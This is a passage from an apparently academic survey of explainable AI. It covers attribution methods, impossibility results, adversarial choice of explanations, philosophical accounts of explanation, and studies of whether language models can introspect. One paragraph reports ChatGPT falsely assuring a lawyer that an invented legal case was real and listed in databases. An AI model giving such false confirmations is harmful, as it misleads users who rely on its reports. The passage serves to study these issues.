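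*Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) reports similar results for models that pick out the relevant object in a scene. It uses Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement), to measure how closely the feature rankings match across all the models. Although the models performed about equally well, the average W was 0.32 for one type and 0.07 for another. When the comparison included only correct predictions, the averages rose to 0.40 and 0.14.

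*Position* (2026) concludes that an explanation's stability depends on the combination of model and explanation method. It cites work on medical images in which saliency maps were more useful for one network than another and their reproducibility across networks was low.

*GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between explanation methods to differences in how they fill in absent features and how they handle features that act together. It then looks for groups of inputs on which the methods agree. Identifying these groups could help warn users when the choice of method matters.

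### What a complete score leaves open

Keeping to one respectable method to avoid these conflicts may still leave a common reader question unanswered. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the scores may fail to show what the model would do if a feature changed a little.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. As before, a *complete* method is one whose scores φⱼ add up to the change in output from the baseline:

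φ₁ + … + φₙ = f(x) − E[f(X)],

where X is drawn from the baseline, which can be one reference input or a whole population. A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of separate one-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ), feature j gets the same score as it would if fⱼ were the whole model. Integrated gradients have both properties, and so does SHAP in the common version that breaks correlations.

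Suppose a lender's score depends only on x, the amount an applicant already owes, scaled so that the baseline is 0 and this applicant's value is 1. The lender might use any of these three models.

| Model | Formula | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Complete score | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Peaked | 4x up to 0.5, then 3 − 2x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Dipped | 1 − x up to 0.5, then x | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |

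With a single feature, completeness alone fixes the feature's attribution score at f(1) − f(0). The straight and peaked models both rise by 1 overall, so the feature's attribution score is 1 in both. For the peaked model, integrated gradients produces this score by averaging a slope of 4 over the first half of the line and −2 over the second. But if the applicant borrows slightly more, the straight model raises her score and the peaked model lowers it. In the dipped model, the feature's attribution score is 0, although the model behaves exactly like the straight one near the applicant's position.

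An applicant who knows only that her debt scored 1 can't tell whether borrowing more would help. Suppose she guesses "yes" with probability p. She is right with probability p if the lender uses the straight model and 1 − p if it uses the peaked one. Whatever p is, these average to 1/2, so she does no better than someone who ignores the score and tosses a coin.

### What the theorem proves and assumes

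The general theorem has the same structure. Choose any two behaviours that a model might have near the input, such as a particular rise and a particular fall. A reader then uses any rule that looks only at the attribution to decide which behaviour the model has. Specificity is the rule's lowest chance of being right about any model that rises in the chosen way, and sensitivity is its lowest chance for any model that falls in the chosen way. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

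specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

which is the best that random guessing can achieve.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood in question. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that have either behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size can be. The proof then constructs a model with the desired behaviour near the input and changes it elsewhere until the method gives whatever score is required. Linearity makes it possible to do this one feature at a time.

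The theorem is about what a reader can infer from a single method's scores, and it would hold even if every complete and linear method gave identical scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* misstates it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

It is also a worst-case result. It shows that a reader can't rule out something like the peaked model from the scores alone, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models. For evidence on this point, Bilodeau and colleagues study a simple family of one-feature models, axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. For a suitable baseline, a complete and linear score has the opposite sign to the slope at least a quarter of the time.

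They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five with tables and three with images. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output responded to the feature at all, within about 10 per cent of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images. These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, although the experiments used small networks and judged the scores only by simple cut-offs.

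### What escapes the theorem

If the model is linear, its slope is the same everywhere and can be read from the scores. The gradient also gives the right answer for a small enough change, as it does for all three lending models. LIME and SmoothGrad are not complete and linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but this doesn't guarantee that they work. Bilodeau and colleagues leave the version of SHAP that keeps correlations to future work.

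The theorem doesn't cover the two-sign alarm either, because each sign has only two values, so it can't change by a small amount. A complete method's total is exactly the difference between the output and the baseline's output, and problems arise when readers use that total to answer a different question.

For a question about altered inputs, the direct approach is to run the model on them. Bilodeau and colleagues had to do this in their experiments to find the correct answers, using 20 altered copies of each input. They also prove a guarantee for a test that tries n random changes. Suppose the output can't change faster than L times the change in the feature. The test is for whether a change of up to δ in the feature can move the output by ε or more. It never raises a false alarm about a feature that has no effect, and it detects a feature that has one with probability

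1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92 per cent chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 runs for a detection rate above 90 per cent. That may still be practical if each run takes a few milliseconds, but the number needed for hundreds of pixels would not be.

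### When the explainer has something to lose

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers what happens when the people choosing a record may not want a true one. A company that builds a skin cancer detector and the doctors who use it both want the system to work, so the company has reason to look for the most helpful explanation. But when a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision, so the bank would prefer one that gives her no grounds to do so.

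Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model's decisions have no single correct explanation. If so, this conflict matters more, because an examiner has no correct explanation to compare the bank's version with. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model itself and the reference data, and defend each choice as reasonable. It can therefore pick the most convenient of several defensible records without lying.

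The choices made in producing an explanation can change the result. Four explanation methods gave visibly different scores for the same person and the same income model. On the German loan data, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. On a diabetes data set, linear regression and a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP scores could differ even for a patient for whom they made the same prediction. In a constructed example with two groups of people, changing the reference data from one group to everybody moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

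People can also deliberately make explanations look innocuous, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Ordinary choices already give the explainer enough room.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can run the bank's model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly, for instance by comparing its decisions for different groups. This is good advice for an examiner, but a rejected applicant usually can't run the model and may have only the explanation.

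The description of post-hoc explanations as "to a certain degree, incontestable" fits some records better than others. An applicant can hardly dispute a score of 0.3 for income, because the number depends on choices she never saw. If the bank gives her a counterfactual instead, an examiner can check it by running the model once.

A cooperative context can also become adversarial. Bordt and colleagues count medical diagnosis as cooperative only "to a degree". If a patient dies, a panel that a vendor designed to help nurses may become evidence in a dispute, and the hospital and the family may want it to support different conclusions.

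### How much freedom remains after fixing the choices

Fixing the question, the method and the baseline before the model makes any decisions removes much of this freedom to choose an explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers, and it offers a ten-item checklist for reporting them. If everything on such a list is fixed, a given model and case have only one set of scores, apart from random variation in sampling, so the bank could no longer run six methods and show the applicant the most favorable result.

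Reporting the choices after the decision achieves less than fixing them beforehand, because the bank can still try several combinations before reporting one. If the bank fixes the choices itself, it can pick a rule that suits it in most cases. A regulator would have to decide whether to compare an applicant with successful applicants, all applicants or people like her. None of these comparisons is neutral, but a public rule at least lets people argue about the choice before it affects anyone.

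Even a strict rule about explanation methods leaves the vendor free to choose the model. A vendor that must use SHAP with a baseline of neither sign can still sell either of the two linear alarms, and that choice determines whether the panel ranks lactate or blood pressure first. Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner would find it hard to argue that a model with good accuracy is the wrong one just because another gives different explanations.

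Requiring several methods to agree wouldn't solve this. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows that developers can train a model in a way that controls how much the methods disagree. That may spare users some confusion, but if the model was trained to produce agreement, the agreement is poor evidence that the record answers the reader's question.

Fixing the method also doesn't restore information that the scores leave out. The peaked lending model gets a score of 1 every time, and the applicant still doesn't know whether to borrow more. A 2023 blog post by Jessica Hullman describes a talk in which Ulrike von Luxburg, who wrote the adversarial paper with Bordt, raised a related problem for cooperative settings. SHAP can describe a model faithfully if the model's features act separately, but people hardly need help understanding such models. When many features interact, a single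 score averages over a huge number of combinations.

The freedom to choose among explanations shrinks most when the fixed question is about the decision itself rather than how much each input contributed to it. "Would the alarm have sounded if this patient's lactate had been normal?" has the same answer for both linear alarms and the original one, which is yes, because her blood pressure was low. Larger models that agree on real cases may still differ on altered ones. In an experiment by Bordt and colleagues, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model of the German loan data also worked for another. But each of those answers is a fact about a particular model, and the applicant needs the answer for the model that refused her. If she or a regulator chooses the question, the bank can also no longer answer only the convenient ones.

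## Which factors mattered and why the model concluded as it did

Even an applicant who can choose her question has to decide what she means by "why". She may want to know which inputs the output depended on, how the model turned those inputs into the output, why training produced a model that works that way, or whether the conclusion is right given the facts about her and the world. A correct answer to one of these questions can leave the others open.

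### A pneumonia model that scored asthma as good news

Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a model, trained on past patients' records, that predicted a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The model lowered the risk score if the patient had asthma, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. It did so because hospitals had treated pneumonia patients with asthma as urgent cases, often in intensive care, and the extra care had brought their death rate below that of other patients.

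Some invented figures show how this happens. Suppose that 11 per cent of patients without asthma died under ordinary care and 6 per cent of patients with asthma died under intensive care. Suppose too that 20 per cent of patients with asthma would have died under ordinary care, a figure missing from the records because hospitals never gave them ordinary care. A minimal model predicts the risk of death, p, from asthma alone:

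log(p / (1 − p)) = b + wA,

where A is 1 for a patient with asthma and 0 for anyone else. Training sets b and w so that the predictions match the records as closely as possible. With only two groups it can match both exactly, which gives

w = log(0.06/0.94) − log(0.11/0.89) = −0.66.

If hospitals had given everyone ordinary care, the same calculation would have used 0.20 in place of 0.06, and w would have been +0.70.

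| Question | Answer for a patient with asthma | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| On which inputs did the output depend? | On asthma, which lowered the predicted risk from 11 to 6 per cent. | Rerun the model with A set to 0. |
| By what computation did the model reach it? | It added −0.66 to b and converted the sum to a probability. | Read the formula and its weights. |
| Why did training produce this model? | In the records, asthma went with intensive care and fewer deaths. | Study the records and the hospitals' practice. |
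| Do facts about the world justify the conclusion? | Yes, as a forecast for a patient who will get intensive care. No, as a reason to withhold it, since her risk would then be 20 per cent. | Find out what happens to such patients without intensive care. |

Caruana and colleagues used a readable model, in which a person can inspect each feature's contribution directly, so nobody had to doubt which features the model depended on. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, cite the Caruana paper for the view that explanations make it easier to find and correct rules that lead to inaccurate outputs. The rule that asthma lowers risk was accurate about the records, and only someone who knew how hospitals treat asthma could see the danger. A panel showing "asthma: lower risk" would have been faithful to the model, but a hurried nurse could still have taken it as a reason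 to worry less about the patient.

For a large neural network, the questions about computation and training are much harder to answer. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) uses Anders Søgaard's terms to distinguish the two difficulties. A model has *inference opacity* if experts cannot say why an input leads to an output, and *training opacity* if they cannot say how the training data led to the model's weights. The weights depend even on the order of the training examples, so in practice nobody can predict them from the data. The asthma formula has almost no opacity of either kind, but using it in a hospital could still lead to patients' deaths.

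### Deriving an output from the weights

Whether a list of factors counts as an explanation depends partly on what an explanation is, and philosophers of science have proposed several accounts. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in the late 1940s that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises, at least one of which is a law. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a steel bearing that moves across a table. Its movement follows from the law that magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and the fact that someone has brought a magnet close.

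Erasmus and colleagues argue that a network's output has an explanation of the same kind. Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, quotes their recipe for an image classifier, which is to list the architecture, every weight and every input value, add the rule that the network assigns the most probable class, and deduce the classification. For the two-sign alarm, the derivation takes one line: if A = B = 1, then f = 1 − max(0, −1) = 1, which is above 0.5, so the alarm sounds. For a large network it would take billions of lines, but they hold that complexity makes no difference to whether something is an explanation. If a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from a hundred smaller laws that together imply that law. The longer derivation is only harder to understand. On their view, networks are already explainable, but people lack *interpretation*, which Erasmus and colleagues define as turning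 one explanation into another that is easier to understand.

Páez thinks that this is either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means only that something inside the computer caused the output. If it means a true text that someone could write down, he thinks it is false for two main reasons. First, he argues that nobody can verify the weights, because many different settings fit the training data equally well. Second, he argues that a list of weights is not a law, because Hempel required laws to be general and the list describes only one artefact.

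The objection about verification seems weak. The training data can't reveal which of many equivalent settings a model has, but a developer can read the weights from a file. The objection does hold for a rejected applicant, who has no such access. The objection about laws is better founded, and Páez adds that Hempel's account explains single events, so it couldn't explain a whole model anyway. But the objection about laws mainly affects whether the derivation deserves Hempel's label. Someone who has worked through the alarm's one-line derivation knows how that output came about, even if the formula isn't a law.

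A more serious problem with derivation is that it allows irrelevant premises. Every patient who has high lactate and wears a blue gown sets off the alarm, and the alarm follows from that rule as validly as from the real one. Hempel's version for chance events has the same problem, because it requires only that a statistical law make the event probable. It would accept "94 per cent of pneumonia patients with asthma survive" as the explanation of why one of them survived, even though asthma didn't help that patient survive.

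### Difference-making, contrast and mechanism

Erasmus and colleagues accept that James Woodward's account may handle relevance better. On his account, a factor explains an outcome if intervening on that factor, without changing anything else that could affect the outcome by another route, would change the outcome. The blue gown is irrelevant because changing its colour never affects the alarm. For a patient with both signs, removing lactate alone changes nothing, but removing it while blood pressure is held at normal stops the alarm. Lactate can therefore make a difference, and a full answer has to include the conditions under which it does.

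Computer models suit this account unusually well because anyone with access can change an input and run the model again. A counterfactual explanation and a single-feature removal score each give the result of one such experiment. A SHAP score averages the results of many, and a reader can't recover the individual results from the average. This is why the either-sign and both-signs alarms get the same scores.

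Other philosophers stress that people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Peter Lipton argued that an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another should cite a difference between their causal histories. Tim Miller, who reviewed research in psychology and the social sciences for AI researchers, reported that everyday explanations also work this way. For example, if someone asks why a model gave a 70-year-old with pneumonia and asthma a lower risk than another 70-year-old, the answer may be her asthma. If they ask why her risk is higher than that of a 30-year-old with asthma, the answer may be her age. In an attribution, the baseline is the alternative, so readers of a panel that doesn't state the baseline have to guess at the comparison.

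Other accounts hold that explaining something means describing the mechanism that produced it. In Wesley Salmon's version, an explanation identifies the causal processes involved and the points at which they interact. Noise-cancelling headphones, for example, work because a second sound wave with inverted phase interferes with the first. Later versions require a complete description of the parts and activities that regularly produce the phenomenon. In a network, the parts are its units and connections, so a method that uses only inputs and outputs can't provide this description. For example, the two-sign alarm and its double, A + B(1 − A)², compute the output differently but have the same counterfactuals, the same sufficient sets and, with a baseline of neither sign, the same Shapley values.

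| What an explanation has to supply | Attribution | Counterfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A derivation from a general rule | No. Complete scores add up to the output for one case, but no rule connects them to other cases. | No. It states one consequence of the rule and leaves out the rule. |
| A difference under intervention | Partly. Removal scores and gradients report one kind of change, while SHAP and integrated gradients average over many. | Yes, for the change that it states. |
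| A contrast with an alternative | Yes, if the panel names the baseline. | Yes. The altered input is the alternative. |
| A mechanism | No | No |

Counterfactuals do better than attributions as explanations, but neither comes close to satisfying every account of what an explanation is. People who deny that post-hoc records are explanations often seem to expect a description of the mechanism that produced the decision, while people who defend the records tend to be thinking of which factors made a difference to it.

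### The case against post-hoc records

Cynthia Rudin (2019) attacked post-hoc explanations as part of an argument for readable models. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, developed a similar attack into a legal argument against requiring them. Their combined reasoning has four premises:

1. A post-hoc method explains a model by building a second, simpler model that imitates it.
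2. The imitation must sometimes be wrong, because an imitation that always matched the original could replace it.
3. The imitation's reasons are not the reasons behind the original model's output.
4. People who ask for an explanation want the actual reasons, so that they can trust the decision, contest it or plan around it.

If this is true, a law that requires post-hoc explanations promises people one thing and gives them another, which is what "switch" refers to in Babic and Cohen's title.

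### Does every method imitate the model?

LIME uses a second model, a linear formula fitted to the original model's outputs around one case. Babic and Cohen direct their argument at LIME and its close relatives, among which they count SHAP. Gradients, single-feature removal, counterfactual explanations and sufficient sets are calculated from the original model and don't need a second one.

SHAP is a harder case. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates Shapley values with two friends who share a taxi. The ride costs $10 if Alice calls first and $15 if Bob does, and the second passenger brings the fare to $20 either way. Averaging what each passenger adds to the fare over the two orders gives shares of $7.50 for Alice and $12.50 for Bob, which total $20.

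That calculation is exact. Given the fares, $7.50 is Alice's average addition to the cost, just as 0.5 is each sign's average addition to the alarm's output. Yet Babic and colleagues group SHAP with LIME as an approximation. They are right about software that samples a few orders to save time, though the sampling error shrinks as the software samples more. They are also right about a reader who takes the two shares as what each person would pay alone, because Bob alone would pay $15, not $12.50. But exact attributions are not approximations of the model, so an argument about imperfect imitations doesn't apply to them. They can still mislead a reader who takes them as the answer to a different question.

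### Must an imitation be wrong?

Páez and Hatherley et al. both quote Rudin's statement that explanations "must be wrong". Rudin's reason is that an explanation that matched everything the model computes would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Babic and Cohen make the same point, writing f for the black box and h for the readable function that approximates it. They observe that h could match f everywhere only if h = f.

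The argument works for an explanation that has to be readable and cover every possible input, but most post-hoc records cover one case. A ReLU network is exactly linear over all the inputs that switch on the same units, so a linear formula can be completely accurate around one patient and still be useless as a replacement for the network. Similarly, the statement "this alarm would have sounded even with normal lactate" is completely true of the patient with both signs, but a hospital could not use it as an alarm. Aytekin's decision trees match the network everywhere, but they are too large to read. The premise therefore has to be limited to readable explanations that cover every input, and it then no longer shows that any particular record is wrong about the case it describes.

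Babic and Cohen illustrate the danger with an imaginary law school that selects applicants by their college grade average and their score on the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They generated data for 150 students. A linear model misclassified nine of them and a small neural network misclassified six, so the school uses the network. It explains the network's decisions with a straight line that approximates the network's curved boundary. The line and the curve almost coincide around an LSAT score of 165. At 175, a grade average of about 3.0 is enough according to the line, but the network requires at least 3.4, so an applicant who relied on the line would aim for too low an average.

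LIME would fit a new line for an applicant who scored 175, as its defenders can point out, but that helps with understanding a past decision more than with planning. Planning usually means moving to a different part of the graph, where the old line may be badly wrong. Searching the network itself for a counterfactual would have given her the figure of 3.4. Babic and Cohen acknowledge that an applicant with access to the network could answer her question by running it on different combinations of scores, and they don't object to that in principle. Their example is therefore a stronger objection to the straight line than to explaining the network after the fact.

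### Are the reasons the model's own?

Because the method fits a new line for each applicant, two applicants who compare their explanations may find that the rule used to explain one rejection would have admitted the other applicant. Babic and Cohen call such explanations insincere by design, though they say they don't mean to treat the algorithm as a person. They compare the school to someone who turns a man down after a date because he is under six feet tall. The man later sees that person with a new partner who is 5 feet 8.

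The man has a fair complaint because he heard a general rule that his date did not follow. A LIME formula doesn't have to be a general rule. If the notice includes a warning that the formula holds only for applicants with similar scores, two different formulas are no more contradictory than two measurements of a hill's slope at different places. But few rejection notices are likely to include that warning, and without it most people would assume that everyone faced the same rule.

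Babic and Cohen also compare an explanation algorithm to a court clerk. A defendant asks the clerk why the judge refused him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions, sees that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma in prison, and tells the defendant he was refused because he had no diploma. But the judge may never have considered diplomas. Those who got parole might also all have been wearing blue T-shirts, and Babic and Cohen argue that an explanation algorithm could not distinguish between the two patterns.

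This comparison overlooks that LIME and SHAP run the model on new inputs, while the clerk can only look back at decisions the judge has already made. Running new inputs is like asking the judge about the same defendant with a diploma and then in a blue T-shirt. If only the diploma changes the answer, that shows which of the two the judge relies on. The comparison does fit the versions of SHAP that keep the correlations between features, because, as Janzing and colleagues showed, they can credit a feature merely for accompanying one that the model uses. It would also fit a method that only studied a log of past decisions.

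Another reply accepts that the imitation works differently from the model but denies that this makes it worthless. Scientists often use models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, treats a gas as if its molecules did not attract each other, yet it helps students understand why a sealed can bursts in a fire. Hatherley and colleagues quote an earlier paper by Páez that makes the same point. A LIME formula can likewise be seen as an idealised model of a network, or what the philosopher Fleisher calls a "model of a model". It simplifies the network and sets minor influences to zero, which draws attention to the pattern the reader cares about.

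This answers the claim that a false model can never give understanding. Whether a particular LIME formula gives understanding depends on what it leaves out. The gas law omits forces that hardly matter at ordinary pressures, and engineers know roughly when those forces start to matter. For the two-sign alarm, LIME's formula leaves out the interaction between the signs, which is the whole rule. A nurse who learned the formula would wrongly expect a patient with both signs to score higher than a patient with one. The same simplification would be harmless in a network whose inputs act almost separately. Someone has to check which situation applies, and can start with LIME's own measure of fit.

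### Do people want the model's reasons?

The remaining premise concerns what an explanation is for. Babic and Cohen draw on the philosophy of action to distinguish a *motivating* reason, which actually led someone to act, from a *normative* reason, which counts in favour of the act whether or not it motivated anyone. If a bank turns down an applicant because of her race, race is the motivating reason. Her low credit score may be a good normative reason for the same decision, even though it played no part.

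Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar whom Babic and Cohen discuss, argues that the bank owes the applicant only a legitimate reason, not necessarily the actual one. They reject this. Their disappointed man might hear that height is one of many acceptable grounds for turning someone down, although it wasn't the ground in his case, and he would rightly feel that his date was being too clever. A reason that played no part in the decision also doesn't help the applicant decide what to do next. Hatherley and colleagues, who take the other side in the wider debate, agree. In their example, a manager rejects a proposal, citing lack of money, when his real worry is his own position. Lack of money may be a good justification, but finding the money would not change his decision.

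By 2026, Babic and Cohen, now writing with Julian Savulescu, still held that post-hoc methods promise motivating reasons and fail to deliver them. But they now put more emphasis on justification, arguing that people affected by a decision need a justification more than an explanation, and that a reliable and justifiable model can deserve trust even if nobody understands it. Doctors, for example, prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works. Similarly, an appeal court assesses whether a trial judge's stated reasons are sound without trying to discover what the judge was really thinking. Understanding is also not always enough for trust. If a fully transparent system for allocating kidneys marked patients down for driving a red sports car, people who understood it would trust it less.

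The two papers are consistent, because the earlier complaint was about presenting a justification as if it were an explanation. But the later proposal is harder to separate from explanation than it first appears. In its main example, 50 White patients aged 51 to 60 and in poor health take the first 50 places in a queue for kidneys, and 50 Black patients in their twenties and in good health take the rest. Babic and colleagues find this order hard to justify, but allow that it might be acceptable in some circumstances if a coin toss had decided it. A fair shuffle would produce that split about once in 10²⁹ attempts, so nobody would believe the order was random without seeing how the system worked. Babic and colleagues also suggest that a patient's race should perhaps never enter the calculation, whatever the consequences. Checking whether it did means finding out which inputs the output depended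 on.

Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations on more modest grounds. They argue that the black box problem is not one problem with one solution, and that a record can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. They cite research in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. A doctor who can make such predictions has some causal understanding of the model, which on Woodward's account is a good part of explaining it. The paper also recommends combining post-hoc records with information about who built the system, what data they used, and how reliable it has been. That information bears on justification much more directly than a list of factors does.

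Hatherley and colleagues' comparison with human experts is less convincing. Doctors also give reasons that may not match the mental process behind their judgments, and patients rely on them anyway. But a patient can ask a doctor further questions, and a hospital can hold the doctor to the reason given. If both kinds of explanation are often rationalisations, that is also a reason to treat doctors' explanations with more caution. They also cite studies in which explanations improved clinicians' accuracy. Such results matter to a hospital, but Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system of highlighted commas showed that users can do better even when the explanations are false.

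These replies leave the case against post-hoc records narrower than its conclusion suggests. It is an argument against giving people a fitted formula as if it were the rule that decided their case, but it doesn't show that a true statement about what the output depended on explains nothing. Rudin's remark that saliency maps explain nothing "except where the network is looking" comes closer to the limitation. A map may correctly show which pixels the output depended on without showing how the network used them.

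### A faithful record and the world

Scientists often train a model on some natural phenomenon, explain the model, and hope to have learned something about the phenomenon. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this does not follow even if both the model and the explanation are perfect. They describe a chain,

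f ← h\* ← g\*,

in which f is the phenomenon, h\* is the model trained to predict it, and g\* is the explanation of the model. Reliability means that the model's predictions match what happens in the world, while faithfulness concerns only the explanation and the model. Neither test checks whether the model reaches its predictions in the way that the phenomenon produces its outcomes.

DeGrave and colleagues (2021) trained networks to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the markers that show which side is left. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the score far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, which confirmed that the markers influenced the output. The positive and negative X-rays had come from different sources, so the markers happened to predict the label. The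 networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals. The maps had correctly shown what influenced the output, but they marked lung damage and printed letters in the same way, so only people who knew what radiologists look for and where the images came from could tell which highlighted features were signs of disease.

Testing at other hospitals exposed that shortcut because the coincidence did not hold there, but such testing might not always reveal a shortcut. If sick patients everywhere lay differently on the X-ray table from healthy ones, a model that detects posture and a model that detects disease would make identical predictions for every patient anyone could test, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. One sick patient who lay like a healthy person would show which feature a model was detecting. Researchers would have to suspect posture already in order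 to find or create that case deliberately, for example on a ward that positions everyone the same way.

Oh and Jin then remove the shortcut and imagine two models that match the phenomenon on every input. One works as the phenomenon does, and the other reaches the same outputs by a different route. Both are perfectly reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist who has the first model and believes its explanation is true of the world is right only by luck, because she would have had the same evidence with the second.

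This seems correct about mechanisms but less clearly correct about causes. Oh and Jin include causal and counterfactual relations in what they call the structure of a phenomenon. But if a model's outputs matched real outcomes even when someone deliberately changed the inputs, any true statement about what would change the output would also be true of the outcome. Such a perfect match would show which inputs affect the outcome, though not how. Ordinary training data are far from enough to produce it. In the pneumonia example, the records contained no asthma patients under ordinary care, and the model's prediction for such a patient was wrong by 14 percentage points.

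One possible way around the problem is to build causal knowledge into the model so that it can only work through the right steps. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model may describe the world correctly at the level of those steps. But the modeller put that structure there, so finding it in the explanation isn't a discovery. The model can also still calculate each step in its own way, so the same doubt applies within each step.

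Scientists can still use post-hoc explanations in a weaker way, as a source of hypotheses about how a phenomenon might work. Even this takes some outside knowledge, because scientists can't tell a promising hypothesis from an accident of the data using only the model and its explanation. A researcher who saw that asthma lowered the pneumonia score could have proposed that asthma protects the lungs, or that intensive care saves lives. The score fits both ideas equally well, so she would have to find out how the wards had treated these patients, or look at a clinical trial of the treatment, to choose between them.

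## Reasons written by language models, and logs of AI agents

Readers have to interpret SHAP scores and counterfactuals to get a reason from them. A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will write out reasons in full sentences when asked. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the text so far.

Suppose a doctor gives a language model a patient's notes and it answers "sepsis". If the doctor then asks why, the model writes an explanation. Many current models also write a *chain of thought*, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. If the model runs as an *agent*, software lets it call tools, such as a database search, and logs each call and its result.

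An agent's log records what the agent did as it ran, while a chain of thought records only the text the model wrote. It can prove that the model wrote "lactate is high" before "sepsis", but not that the lactate value led to the answer. An explanation written afterwards isn't a record of the decision or of any test on the model, so its value depends on whether a model can describe its own workings.

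### Explanations written after the answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) calls the reasons that language models give for their outputs *exoplanations*. An exoplanation looks like an explanation of an output but cannot be a grounded reflection of the mechanism that produced it. When a user asks a model to explain an earlier answer, the software runs the model again with that answer added to the text, and the model predicts likely next tokens as before. Sarkar argues that if the model has no information about how it produced the answer, its explanation cannot reflect that process. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt makes no difference, because the explanation is still ordinary predicted text.

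One of Sarkar's examples is a New York lawyer who had used ChatGPT to find cases for a legal brief. The lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was and that legal databases contained it. The case did not exist. The lawyer was asking about the world rather than about the model, but he still treated a second output as a check on the first, which is the mistake that worries Sarkar.

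The argument's weak point is its conditional premise. Standard language models contain components called attention heads, which use the network's internal activity at earlier positions in the text while it computes the next token. Some trace of how the model arrived at O can therefore still be available while it writes E. Experiments are needed to determine whether any of that trace affects the explanation.

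### Planting a state and asking about it

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes calling a model's self-report introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. The model's access to the state doesn't have to be direct or infallible. The paper notes that under some accounts of human introspection, including Nisbett and Wilson's (1977), people don't simply observe their own minds either.

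Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested for a causal link of this kind at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He recorded a model's internal activity while it processed text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a control text. He then added the resulting pattern to the network during an unrelated conversation, so that he could check the model's description against a known internal state. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the added concept about 20 per cent of the time. They did so before the pattern had influenced any text from which they could have inferred it.

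Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to having a model explain an earlier answer. He inserted the word "bread" into a model's reply where it did not belong, and in its next turn the model called the word an accident. When he also planted a "bread" pattern in the model's internal activity from before the inserted word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its account of an earlier output therefore depended on earlier internal activity, a dependence that Sarkar's argument rules out. But its account of having intended the word was false, because Lindsey had written it.

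*Latent Introspection* (2026) planted a concept in a language model during the first turn of a conversation and removed it before the second, so the transcript was identical with and without it. Under some prompts, the model's responses still carried information about which concept had been planted.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, used a test that did not require interpreting a model's prose. They showed three smaller models a text with ten labelled positions, planted a concept at one position or at none, and asked for the position. The models averaged 44, 54 and 66 per cent correct, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the positions. These rates are for favourable cases, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best. In one setting, a model named a position in 87 per cent of the runs with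 no planted concept. The researchers also found a small group of attention heads that affected whether a model named any position, and one or two heads in a later layer that helped to select which one.

A model's correct description of itself may be a good guess that an outsider could have made. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) therefore argues for a stricter test, in which a model must describe itself better than a different model can from the same text. An overview in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed evidence on this test. Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues found that models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

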